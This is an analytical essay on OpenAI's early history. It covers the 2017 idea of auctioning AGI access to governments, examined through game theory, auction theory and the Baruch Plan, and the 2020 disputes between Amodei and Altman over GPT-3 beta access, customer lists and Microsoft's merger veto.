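The December email does not have this weakness, but it is still an opponent's description of the plan. Neither Farrow and Marantz nor the Chinese summaries of Roose quote a document in which Brockman or Sutskever set out the plan. Slides or minutes from the company meeting would be better evidence than several more interviews, because they would show what the executives told their own staff before anyone had a reason to exaggerate the plan or play it down.

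Musk's lawsuit might have revealed such a document, since it depended on what OpenAI's leaders intended in 2017. The closest thing in the emails that OpenAI published during the case is Brockman's "Government project". The phrase shows that he was thinking about a role for government before he heard Hedley's presentation, but it could describe nationalization or an international laboratory as easily as a sale. The New Yorker quotes Sutskever's deposition on the attempt to remove Altman in 2023 but does not cite it on the countries plan. It also quotes a diary that Brockman kept in 2017, where he worried about whether OpenAI could honestly call itself committed to being a nonprofit, and asked himself what would "take me to $1B". The quoted entries show that he was thinking about money that year, both for OpenAI and for himself, but none mentions selling anything to governments.

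The New Yorker's reporters disclosed connections to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Their publisher, Condé Nast, has an agreement that lets OpenAI display its content in search results, and both reporters are parties to a class action that accuses Anthropic of using their books without permission. If these connections biased the reporters, it is not clear which company they would favor.

Whether OpenAI "meant to sell AGI" depends largely on what the governments would have received, which the retellings of Roose's article leave unclear. A government with rights to the technology might have run its own copy of AGI outside OpenAI's control, while one with priority access might have had to use a system that OpenAI still operated and could switch off. OpenAI could therefore sincerely deny having considered an outright sale even if it had considered selling access. Brockman very likely wanted, for a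 time, to raise money by having governments compete for either rights or access, and Sutskever probably did too. There is no evidence that they made an offer to any government or decided which of the two to sell.

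## Would an auction among governments have worked, and would it have fed an arms race?

As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI never proposed the countries plan to a government, so nobody knows how one would have responded. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives some idea. According to PC Gamer, Jack Clark used one of its terms when he described the plan to The New Yorker, calling it "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every country has to pay OpenAI because the plan makes refusing "kind of dangerous".

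### Clark's prisoner's dilemma in numbers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had competed. To see whether the plan fits, suppose that two rival states are interested and that OpenAI will give AGI to any state that funds it. The numbers here are invented. A state that has AGI alone gains 10, a state whose rival has it alone loses 30, and funding OpenAI costs 5. If both have AGI, their advantages cancel out and each has lost only its 5. One state's results are then:

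| | Rival funds OpenAI | Rival refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State funds OpenAI | −5 | 5 |
| State refuses | −30 | 0 |

Paying is better in both columns, so both states pay and end at −5, although both would have been at 0 if they had refused. Clark's description is right for these numbers. Most of the pressure to pay comes from fear, because paying leaves a state 25 better off if its rival pays but only 5 better off if its rival refuses.

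The result depends on the price, however. If OpenAI asks for 20, a state still pays when it expects its rival to pay, because −20 is better than −30. When it expects its rival to refuse, it refuses too, because it would be paying 20 for something worth 10. This is a coordination game, in which both states paying and both refusing are stable outcomes. With these values, any fee below 10 gives a prisoner's dilemma and any fee between 10 and 30 gives a coordination game. OpenAI could have raised 58 by charging each state 29, but only if each expected the other to pay.

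A seller who charges that much profits from mistrust between its customers. Hedley's proposal for international coordination would have given governments ways to reassure each other, which would have reduced what they were willing to pay.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same dividing line in a race between two countries that build AGI themselves. In their model, each country chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. The first to get AGI receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If either country hurries, both lose c, which represents the harm from disasters such as losing control of the system. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival hurries has a chance x of being first, where x is less than 0.5. Hurrying alone therefore raises a country's expected benefit by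 (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable once they reach it. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the dividing line is c = 20.

Governments that agreed AGI was very dangerous could therefore have held back together, provided each could check that the others were doing so. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because, in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to hurry will hurry too.

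They also let the game run for many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends it. When that chance is small, countries can more easily hold back, because each has time to punish the other for breaking restraint. This weakens the dilemma Clark described. OpenAI would have needed money every year for a technology that might have been decades away, so two governments that could see each other's payments would have had many chances to jointly stop paying.

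### What could a seller have charged?

The reports mention a bidding war. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller should run an auction when the losers suffer from a rival's victory, which economists call an auction with externalities. The paper begins with Ukraine, which had inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles but were afraid of who else might buy them.

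A state that loses this auction ends at −30, whereas a losing bidder in an ordinary auction is no worse off than before. Winning at a price p leaves a state with 10 − p, which is more than −30 as long as p is below 40, so it should keep bidding up to that price. Two such bidders push the price to 40. The winner then pays 40 for something worth 10 and ends at −30, the same as the loser. Both would have been better off without the auction.

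OpenAI could have earned still more by selling nothing. Suppose it announces these rules before anyone pays:

- If both states take part, each pays just under 30 and OpenAI sells to neither.
- If only one takes part, OpenAI sells AGI to that state for just under 10.
- If neither takes part, nobody pays and nobody gets anything.

Both states take part, because a state that stays out loses 30 if its rival joins, and a state that joins alone can buy AGI for slightly less than it is worth. The seller collects almost 60. Jehiel and colleagues proved that no scheme can earn more if states are free to stay away. The seller does best by keeping AGI whenever any sale would harm the other states by more than the buyer gains, and here the harm is 30 and the gain is 10.

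| Arrangement | OpenAI receives | Each state ends at | Who has AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both states refuse to deal | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Both pay a fee of 5 | 10 | −5 | Both |
| Bidding war | 40 | −30 | One |
| Both pay to prevent a sale | 60 | −30 | Neither |

No report suggests that Brockman wanted to be paid for withholding AGI, which would have been hard to distinguish from extortion. But the calculation shows that China and Russia would have made the auction valuable mainly because they and the United States feared each other. In Jehiel and colleagues' model, the harm to a losing state depends on who wins, and the seller should threaten each state with a sale to the rival it fears most. If the only bidders had been American allies, each losing perhaps 2 when another one won, none would have bid more than 12.

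The result still holds when bidders hide what they would pay. Jehiel and colleagues gave an example with two bidders, each of whom privately knows what the object is worth to it and how much its winning would harm the other. Both amounts are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller's best scheme earns about 1.11 on average, compared with about 0.42 if losing did no harm. Each bidder pays at least 3/8, even one with no chance of winning, and the seller keeps the object more than half the time.

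Ukraine did something similar when it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States provided $350 million in economic aid, $350 million toward dismantling the weapons, and another $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have canceled about $900 million of debt. Ukraine had other reasons to disarm, since keeping the arsenal working would have cost an estimated $5 billion a year. Jehiel and colleagues claimed only that their model added an economic element to the explanation.

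In their model, only one buyer can have the object for sale, which fits Brockman's idea poorly if he wanted all the established nuclear powers to get AGI. Vesperoni (2014), in *War profiteering*, studied a dealer who can arm both sides of a conflict over resources. Selling to both is always the most profitable choice when whatever one side gains the other loses, but not always otherwise. Governments that saw AGI as a struggle for a fixed amount of world power would have been close to the case in which the dealer earns most by supplying everyone.

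### Why 2017 was a bad time to hold the auction

OpenAI had only a research program to sell, whereas Ukraine already had missiles. If a government thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the winner would ever receive AGI, its expected gain from winning and expected harm from losing would both shrink to a twentieth, and its highest bid would fall from 40 to 2. A rich state could also have built its own laboratory instead of buying from OpenAI. If Sutskever's estimate of the hardware cost was right, the American or Chinese government could have afforded one.

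A deal would also have been nearly impossible to enforce. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself to its announced rules, including a promise to sell to nobody. They accept that the analysis is more complicated without this assumption, because buyers who expect the seller to renegotiate will behave differently from the start. In the example, a seller that had collected 60 for withholding AGI could hold a bidding war between the same two states the next day. Ukraine could answer that worry by destroying missiles while others watched, but if OpenAI had deleted a program, its researchers would still have known how to write another one. A government that had paid for years also could not easily have sued if OpenAI failed to deliver the system or delivered it to someone else first.

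The United States presented a bigger difficulty, because it was both a likely bidder and the government with authority over the seller. The auction model assumes that no buyer can take the object by force. Washington could have forbidden a sale to China or Russia or taken over the company, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly expected a government to do so eventually. If foreign governments expected the same, they would have bid very little, and the United States would have faced no serious rival bids. The auction would have become a negotiation with one customer that did not have to buy. Researchers can resign if their laboratory is seized, but that loss is unlikely to be as large as the price of a bidding war among great powers.

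Copying would have reduced the price further. A buyer that received the program itself could pass it on or lose it to spies, so neither OpenAI nor the winner could guarantee exclusive access to AGI. Even the atomic bomb, which needs rare materials and huge factories, did not stay secret for long. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union information that a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, calls a key factor in Soviet progress. The Soviets still had to produce the plutonium themselves, whereas someone who stole a finished AI system would need only enough computers to run it.

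OpenAI could have prevented copying by keeping AGI on its own servers and selling access. But that would have made the product much less attractive to Russia or China, because OpenAI or the American government could have cut off access in a crisis, when the buyer needed it most.

States could also have cooperated against the seller. Jehiel and colleagues found that an agreement among buyers to stay out of the auction is unstable if they cannot pay one another, because one of them can always break it and buy cheaply. Companies that arrange such payments risk prosecution under competition law, but states can include them in a treaty. When buyers can pay each other, they can usually find an agreement that leaves them all better off than the auction would, although a seller who anticipates it can design new rules to break it up. Jehiel and colleagues thought such an understanding between the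 United States and Russia over Ukraine's weapons was likely.

The plan would therefore probably have failed to raise billions. A government might have paid a modest amount for research and influence, as governments often do, but OpenAI would not have needed an auction for that.

### The case for selling to several powers

Beyond the money, the plan's supporters had a better argument: if AGI was going to be as powerful as they believed, states would get involved whatever OpenAI did, and the worst outcome might be for one state to have it alone. Altman still takes the risk of one party controlling advanced AI seriously. In October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he described three possible endings to employees, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". Someone who fears that ending has a reason to want several holders who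 can restrain one another. If several states had funded one laboratory, they might also have felt less need to race each other with their own.

AI may not allow the kind of balance that exists between nuclear powers. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can let a rival have more without much fear. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off at that point, but they see no obvious point at which the value of AI does. If two states had AGI, the one that improved its version faster might still gain a decisive lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also think accidents with AI would be harder to prevent than accidents with nuclear weapons. Every additional holder of AGI would be another place where an accident could happen.

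The nuclear powers also did not get their weapons from a common supplier whose income depended on their fear of each other. An arrangement meant to create a balance would give everyone the technology at the same time and on equal terms, whereas in an auction the highest bidder gets it first or gets most of it.

The argument that one shared laboratory would prevent a race works only if governments stop funding their own laboratories, and the countries plan would have given them little reason to stop. A state frightened enough to pay OpenAI would also have feared that OpenAI might favor someone else, and could have protected itself by starting a national program while it kept paying.

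For this reason, the plan could have fed an arms race even if it had raised no money. To start a bidding war, OpenAI would have had to persuade each government that AGI was coming, that it would be decisive and that rivals were ready to pay for it. A government that believed all this and declined to bid would have had a strong reason to build AGI itself. It therefore seems right to judge the arms race warning in Amodei's December 2017 email by the effects of the sales pitch as much as by those of any sale. It is less clear how much difference the pitch would have made. China already had its plan to lead the world in AI before Brockman made his proposal, and governments might not have believed a small nonprofit.

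### Shared control and the Baruch Plan

Hedley's alternative was for laboratories and governments to restrain themselves together. In the first example, this means getting both states to stay at 0 even though each would gain by breaking the agreement. The United States tried to solve the same problem in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a large public power authority, led the committee that drew up the original version that March. A group of experts under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised them. Under the plan, an international body would control the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines onward, and countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on transparency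 and on cooperation between the Americans and the Soviets more than on immediate punishment, and could not work without that cooperation.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the talks, made the plan stricter. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains, he added specific penalties for violations, such as illegally owning a bomb, and wanted to stop UN members from using their veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. On 14 June he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that its members were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

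The Soviet Union replied within days with a plan to ban the weapons first. It would not give up its veto, and from its point of view the American offer was obviously flawed, because it would have to open its territory to inspectors at once and stop work on a bomb, while the Americans kept theirs until some later date. On 31 December the Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted, objecting that the American plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to a history by the US Department of Energy. The American plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

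Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. Better terms from Baruch might have changed nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing much from a single case, and think it just as significant that influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up that monopoly.

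An agreement on AGI in 2017 would have been easier in one respect than an agreement on the atomic bomb in 1946. Nobody had AGI, so no country would have had to give up a lead while its rival caught up. But the dangers of AGI were theoretical and many experts dismissed them, whereas by 1946 everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Private companies were also doing most of the AI research, and inspectors would have found it harder to tell a forbidden AI project from ordinary software work than to find a uranium plant.

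Checking may have become more practical since then, because the largest AI systems now need enormous data centers. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a 2026 proposal from former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors for an agreement that would start with the United States and China. They estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large sites that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center.

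The proposal avoids two of the disputes that sank the Baruch Plan. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified compliance, so no country would have to submit to a world authority. If the agreement broke down, each could also destroy the computing capacity its rival had added since the agreement was made. The Americans might build their new data centers in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese theirs in Canada, where the other side could disable them without starting a war. Unlike OpenAI's auction, which would have earned the most when both countries were afraid, this arrangement would at least make a country safer when its rival felt safe. It is doubtful, though, that either government would accept it.

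## What happened over Kanye West and early access to GPT-3?

In 2020, three years after the countries plan, OpenAI's leaders disagreed about who should get to use GPT-3, which was then open only to users the company had chosen. Altman wanted the musician Kanye West to try it, but Jack Clark, who ran policy, objected, and the idea went no further. Amodei came to believe that Altman had not told him about all the customers who were getting access.

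### From staged release to private beta

OpenAI had first held back a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam or abuse. Clark and both Amodeis co-wrote the announcement. OpenAI first published a small version with 124 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

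The delay gave outsiders time to test the smaller versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next larger one and 6.91 for the full model, so the full model was only slightly more credible than the version before it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics thought the company had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI could not have kept the technology to itself for long.

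Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-3 by not publishing the model. It described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and launched an API in June, which let other people's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive GPT-3's continuation. OpenAI (2020) called the API "our first commercial product" in the year-end update that also announced Amodei's departure. Because GPT-3 stayed on its servers, OpenAI could watch for abuse and cut off the people responsible. It promised to cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

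The API began as a private beta, with OpenAI choosing who could try GPT-3. Everyone else had to join a waiting list and explain what they wanted to do with the model. The first users included Reddit, the study app Quizlet and extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute. In September 2020 the Middlebury researchers reported that GPT-3 could imitate extremist writing from a few examples, whereas GPT-2 had needed extra training. OpenAI kept the waiting list until November 2021.

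Under the new system, OpenAI had to make a safety decision about every applicant for GPT-3, whereas it had made four release decisions for GPT-2, one for each version. Each approval could also bring in a paying customer. This mix of safety and commercial concerns helps explain why people inside the company fought over the list of approved users.

### What Altman proposed

According to 龙's summary of Roose's article, Altman met West in 2020 and proposed that he join the private beta, but Clark eventually intervened and stopped this. 量子位 writes that Altman wanted to invite West, but Clark objected as soon as he heard, and the invitation was stopped.

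It is unclear from the two summaries whether West ever heard about the proposal to give him early access to GPT-3. Altman may have raised it when they met, or only with colleagues afterward. International Business Times UK used the word "courted" in its headline, which suggests a longer effort to win West over than the one meeting and one proposal in the summaries. Neither summary suggests that West used GPT-3.

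According to 量子位, Clark thought it too risky to give a public figure like West a powerful model that was still in testing. West had just posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award, during a dispute with his record companies. 龙 adds that West's mental state was extremely unstable, but does not make clear whether this was Clark's judgment, Roose's or 龙's own. Clark may have feared that West would misuse the model, embarrass OpenAI, or both.

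West posted the video on 16 September 2020. If Clark objected soon afterward, the argument took place that fall, about three months after the private beta opened and not long before Clark and Amodei left. West would have been a late addition to the selected users, and many outsiders had already seen what GPT-3 could do.

Amodei does not seem to have taken part. 量子位 says he did not step in, but treats the episode as part of his quarrel with Altman because Clark was his ally on safety and later left with him. 龙 lists it among the business decisions that Amodei could not stand, but quotes nothing he said or wrote about it. For the countries plan, there is at least an email he wrote at the time.

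Neither summary includes a response from Altman or OpenAI about West, though both condense a long article and may have left one out. Neither explains how Clark stopped a proposal from his own chief executive. As policy director, Clark could hardly have overruled Altman, so Altman presumably accepted the objection or decided the idea wasn't worth arguing over.

### What people knew about West in 2020

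Readers in 2026 are likely to judge the proposal by what West did later. In October 2022 he began making openly antisemitic statements, which led Adidas to end its partnership with him, and that December he praised Hitler in an interview. Altman met him before any of this happened, so it would be unfair to say Altman wanted to give GPT-3 to a man known for antisemitism, and wrong to credit Clark with foreseeing it.

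West was already controversial, however. In 2018 he caused outrage by saying that 400 years of slavery sounded like a choice. In July 2020 he announced he was running for president. He got on the ballot in twelve states and was still a candidate when he posted the Grammy video.

The campaign was arguably a better reason for caution than the video. OpenAI had named astroturfing as a reason to cut off a user, and a program that can write thousands of different messages supporting a candidate would be well suited to it. But neither summary lists the campaign among Clark's reasons, and nobody has reported that West wanted GPT-3 for political purposes.

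In the fall of 2020, OpenAI had only a few months of experience with what outsiders did with GPT-3, and some of the early findings, such as Middlebury's, were worrying. The argument over Kanye West's access may seem fussier in hindsight than it was, because OpenAI made a better model available to anyone for free when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### The two customer lists

During the private beta, Amodei asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved. 量子位 reports that he asked because he was worried about misuse. Altman sent him a list, but Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned.

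The summaries differ on the extra names. In 龙's version, the customers on the longer list were also approved, so the complaint was that Altman had given an incomplete answer. 量子位 describes only the first list as internally approved, and says Amodei suspected that management had bypassed the review to speed up the commercial launch. Bypassing the review would be much more serious, because it was OpenAI's first protection against misuse.

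量子位 is less reliable here because it places the dispute before Microsoft's 2019 investment, but the private beta began only in 2020. It may also have exaggerated the accusation, so 龙's more modest version seems safer to rely on.

The difference between the two lists could have an innocent explanation. A growing beta keeps adding users, so a list that was complete when Altman sent it would soon have been out of date. OpenAI might have kept one list of companies and another that included individual developers, or Altman might have sent the only list he knew about. Distinguishing these possibilities from deception would require knowing the dates of both lists, who approved the extra customers and exactly what Amodei asked. The summaries include none of these details, nor any reply from Altman on the matter.

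龙 writes that Amodei had begun to record occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. Any note he made about the lists at the time would show that he did not invent the grievance after leaving. It would be weaker evidence that Altman deceived him, because someone already keeping such a record is more likely to mistake a mix-up for a lie.

Even an accurate list would not have told Amodei everyone who was using GPT-3. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, applied for access, then found a doctoral student who already had it and who ran Porr's requests. Porr used the results to fill a blog, and one post reached the top of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Only a few readers there guessed that a machine had written it. Porr meant it as an experiment, but a spammer could have done the same. Amodei could have seen a case like this as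 a reason to vet customers more strictly, while Altman could have replied that vetting was never going to be the main protection.

### Did it matter who got a preview?

On its own, the West proposal looks like a passing publicity idea. Companies often give celebrities early access to new products, and a rapper might have enjoyed using a text generator for lyrics. Most of the harms OpenAI had warned about involve people who hide their identity. West wanted attention for what he said under his own name, and he already had tens of millions of Twitter followers, so GPT-3 would have added little to his ability to cause harm. In 2017 Amodei had feared that OpenAI would lose control over how governments used AGI, but the company could have ended West's access to GPT-3 at any time.

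The more likely harm was to OpenAI's reputation. In July 2020 Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, posted offensive tweets that an app built on GPT-3 had produced from single words such as "women". If West had shared something similar, far more people would have seen it. OpenAI also had plenty of attention already, and Altman had written on Twitter that month that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much".

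Clark and his allies still had reason to see the proposal as more than a publicity question. Ordinary applicants had to explain their plans and wait, but West would have got in because he had met Altman. If Altman could let in people he knew, the approval process would restrict only those he didn't know. The dispute over the lists would have strengthened this suspicion if Amodei already knew about the longer list, but neither summary makes clear which episode came first.

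Altman's defenders could fairly point out that OpenAI's informal checks worked in West's case: he got nothing, because Clark heard about the idea in time to object and Altman gave way. Amodei, by his own account, learned about the extra customers only when he found the longer list, after they had been added. A safety team that must hear about decisions and then persuade the chief executive has no protection when either step fails, and Amodei later asked for a formal power to stop product releases. From Altman's side, a chief executive normally decides whom the company does business with, and OpenAI would have struggled to sell its first product if researchers could reopen the question for every customer.

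## What else divided Amodei from OpenAI's leaders, and how did he leave?

The argument over GPT-3's users came near the end of a much longer quarrel. From early 2018 Amodei clashed with Altman and Brockman over who should run OpenAI, which research it should keep secret and what it could promise an investor. He kept notes on many of them, and several people who took his side later left with him. As a result, much more evidence has come out for his version than for Altman's.

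### The merge-and-assist clause and Microsoft's billion

OpenAI promised in the merge-and-assist clause of its 2018 Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI wanted to avoid a late race that left no time for safety precautions. If the leading laboratory is sure that its closest rival will join it, it can spend longer on testing without fear of being overtaken.

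Amodei had pushed for the clause, according to Tech Brew. He was annoyed to hear Brockman discuss the Charter on a podcast because Brockman had contributed less to it, according to Hagey and Jin's Wall Street Journal article, which To Vima republished.

In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top. According to Farrow and Marantz's account, which Zvi quotes, Altman agreed to the top demand. But in June, with the deal nearly closed, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He confronted Altman, who denied it existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there.

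The provision mattered because, as 龙 explains, an acquisition was the most likely way for OpenAI to keep its promise. If DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had come within two years of AGI in 2022, the simplest way for OpenAI to help would have been to let DeepMind take over its researchers, software and computers. One of Microsoft's biggest competitors would then have absorbed the laboratory Microsoft had paid for. This would have given Microsoft its strongest reason to refuse, so it would probably have used its veto in exactly the situation that the clause covered. According to 量子位, Amodei asked for wording in the contract that would prevent Microsoft from obstructing OpenAI if OpenAI decided to join an organization closer to AGI.

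The clause still had some value after the veto, because OpenAI could have stopped competing by itself, or lent researchers to the leading project, without a merger. Amodei recalled thinking that "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", which seems exaggerated, because the Charter also covers the distribution of benefits, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions. But stopping without merging would have left OpenAI with a large staff, investors who expected a return and no new models to sell. Its leaders would have been tempted to decide that the rival was not close enough to AGI, or not careful enough, for the promise to apply.

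Large investors often ask for a say over mergers, as Microsoft did, because a bad merger can destroy the value of their investment. Few would put a billion dollars into a company that was free to merge with a competitor. Altman may have thought that Microsoft would walk away without the provision and that OpenAI could not find comparable money elsewhere. That would have been a defensible reason to accept the provision, but not to deny that it was in the contract.

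The accounts differ on what Altman told Amodei. Farrow and Marantz write that Altman made a false statement about the contract's text. In 龙's summary of Roose, Altman said Microsoft had refused the term Amodei wanted, but Amodei believed Altman had either conceded it to close the deal or never raised it. 量子位 writes that Altman promised to handle the matter, failed to get it into the contract and let Amodei think he had discussed it with Microsoft. These could all be parts of one dispute if Altman blamed Microsoft only after Amodei found the provision, because Amodei would hardly have been surprised in June if Altman had blamed Microsoft earlier.

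Altman says he does not remember the confrontation, and 量子位 reports the same answer from Roose's article. Zvi pointedly rewords this as "claims he does not remember". A chief executive could easily forget one term of a complicated deal after seven years, but it would be harder to forget an angry colleague reading out a provision he had just denied existed. The contract could show whether Microsoft had the veto, and the colleague who confirmed the provision would be the best witness to what Altman said about it.

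### Secrecy about risky research

By the time of the Microsoft deal, Amodei had spent a year trying to make OpenAI more secretive. According to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, he began pressing in 2018 for papers to be reviewed before publication. He was concerned about information hazards, meaning knowledge that becomes dangerous when many people have it. Even a paper with no harmful instructions could be hazardous. If OpenAI reported that a larger model had unexpectedly learned a new skill, for example, a rival government would know which research to fund.

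This went against the founders' promise to encourage publishing, but OpenAI was also moving toward publishing less. It wrote in the Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and a year later it released GPT-2 in stages for similar reasons.

Amodei also worried that other countries would break into OpenAI's systems and steal its research. He often wrote memos in his San Francisco apartment on a computer that wasn't connected to any network, then gave colleagues printed copies. He told one colleague that he would not travel to China for fear of being kidnapped. These habits took time and gave him no power over anyone, which suggests that the fear was sincere, even if it was excessive.

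His team's secrecy affected other people more. OpenAI's employees were used to sharing their work in company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and in a shared codebase open to everyone. According to two people with knowledge of the matter, Amodei's safety team, and later the group he led that built GPT-3, made many of their channels and much of their code private. This reduced the risk of leaks and spying, but it also meant that fewer people could check the work or contribute to it. Colleagues outside the group had to rely on its members to learn what the company's most important model could do.

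In the same year, Amodei proposed that OpenAI's planned profit-making arm give access to AGI only to companies and governments that respected democratic and human-rights norms. This rule would have excluded several of the buyers in the countries plan, which he had opposed in December 2017. Other managers argued that OpenAI was in no position to judge whether a government met such standards, and the proposal failed.

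They had a point, since a small laboratory could not investigate governments and would have had to defend every refusal. But it could have used published ratings of political freedom, and without any standard, the decision would have depended on price and on whoever was negotiating. Two years later, OpenAI was judging individual applicants for GPT-3 anyway.

A former OpenAI executive told The Information that Microsoft's investment was delayed by several months because the safety team worried that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not finished training, might already be AGI. The delay infuriated colleagues who wanted the company's new commercial business to get moving. When OpenAI announced the deal in July 2019, it said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which may explain why it mattered whether GPT-3 would count as AGI.

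The worry looks excessive in hindsight, because GPT-3 turned out to be far short of AGI. OpenAI had also called GPT-2's reading comprehension rudimentary. But nobody had yet trained a language model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and Amodei's theory was that size would keep producing new abilities. He said on a podcast in 2023 that GPT-2 had alarmed him, and that he had not known whether he was crazy or had seen something early. The story of the delay comes only from one unnamed executive, who disliked the safety team enough to compare it to a priesthood. If the story is true, Altman had reason to be impatient by June, when Amodei raised another objection to a deal that his side had already held up.

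### Who would run OpenAI and its language models

Amodei and Altman had begun 2018 as allies against Brockman and Sutskever. In 2017, Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to list every employee and their contributions, and OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. After Musk left, Amodei and Altman agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two would not be in charge, and Altman did.

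Soon afterward, at a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman revealed that Altman had also promised him and Sutskever that they could dismiss Altman if they were unhappy with his work. Amodei thought this contradicted Altman's promise to him. Strictly speaking, Altman could have kept both promises by running the company himself while letting his co-founders remove him. But the power to remove him would have put them in charge in an important sense, and Altman had apparently let each side believe it had the stronger position. Hagey and Jin reported this episode from interviews with people at both companies and others close to the leaders. Amodei would make a similar complaint about the Microsoft contract.

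The next fight was over language models. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it entirely. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with Radford, told Brockman no. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to step down rather than accept Brockman, but Altman asked her to stay. At a later staff meeting, Dario Amodei listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, one of which was that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that the executives were using his preferences in their own fight. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

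This dispute decided who would control the research that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the Amodeis won. It had little to do with safety, at least in Hagey and Jin's account. When OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3 a year or two later, the people who wanted more caution about the product had also built it.

Amodei also quarreled with OpenAI's leaders about credit. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei had to ask before he learned that Brockman and Altman were about to present the slides to former President Barack Obama. He was angry that they had left him out. Altman described the terms of Amodei's 2019 promotion to vice president of research in an email to the board that November. Amodei would report to Altman and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and in return he agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

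### The "pandas" and their critics

Colleagues at OpenAI came to call the people around Amodei "the pandas", after the panda costume he had worn to his sister Daniela's wedding. She had married Holden Karnofsky, who founded a philanthropy associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Effective altruists were among the first to treat powerful AI as a serious danger. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, and he and both Amodeis had shared a house for some time. By 2020 the pandas had private Slack channels, met separately, and used safety jargon that many colleagues could not follow.

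Supporters saw the group as the people at OpenAI who took AI's risks most seriously, while others saw a clique. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei would win arguments by simply announcing that the company had to do something because it was morally right, which greatly irritated staff outside the safety teams. 量子位 adds that this made anyone who disagreed with him sound indifferent to safety.

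Amodei's opinion of the leadership was equally harsh. In 龙's summary, he regarded Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Brockman as reckless and power-hungry. Someone who had talked with him told Roose that there was a new crisis every day, and if Amodei didn't throw a fit, Altman would do something else crazy within 24 hours. This person evidently sympathized with Amodei, but the remark also helps explain why others found him exhausting to work with.

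Managers suspected Amodei of using safety to gain control over decisions, while he suspected them of being ready to drop any safety measure that got in the way of business. Both suspicions fit most of what happened, because nearly every precaution he proposed also gave his team more authority. Seven people who worked with him told The Information that he kept trying to gain more control over the technology OpenAI was building. He seems to have cared about both the danger and his own standing. His proposed rule on democracy and human rights would have restricted OpenAI's customers without giving him any personal power, but he also wanted equal publicity with Brockman and Sutskever, which did nothing for safety.

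### The accusation of plotting

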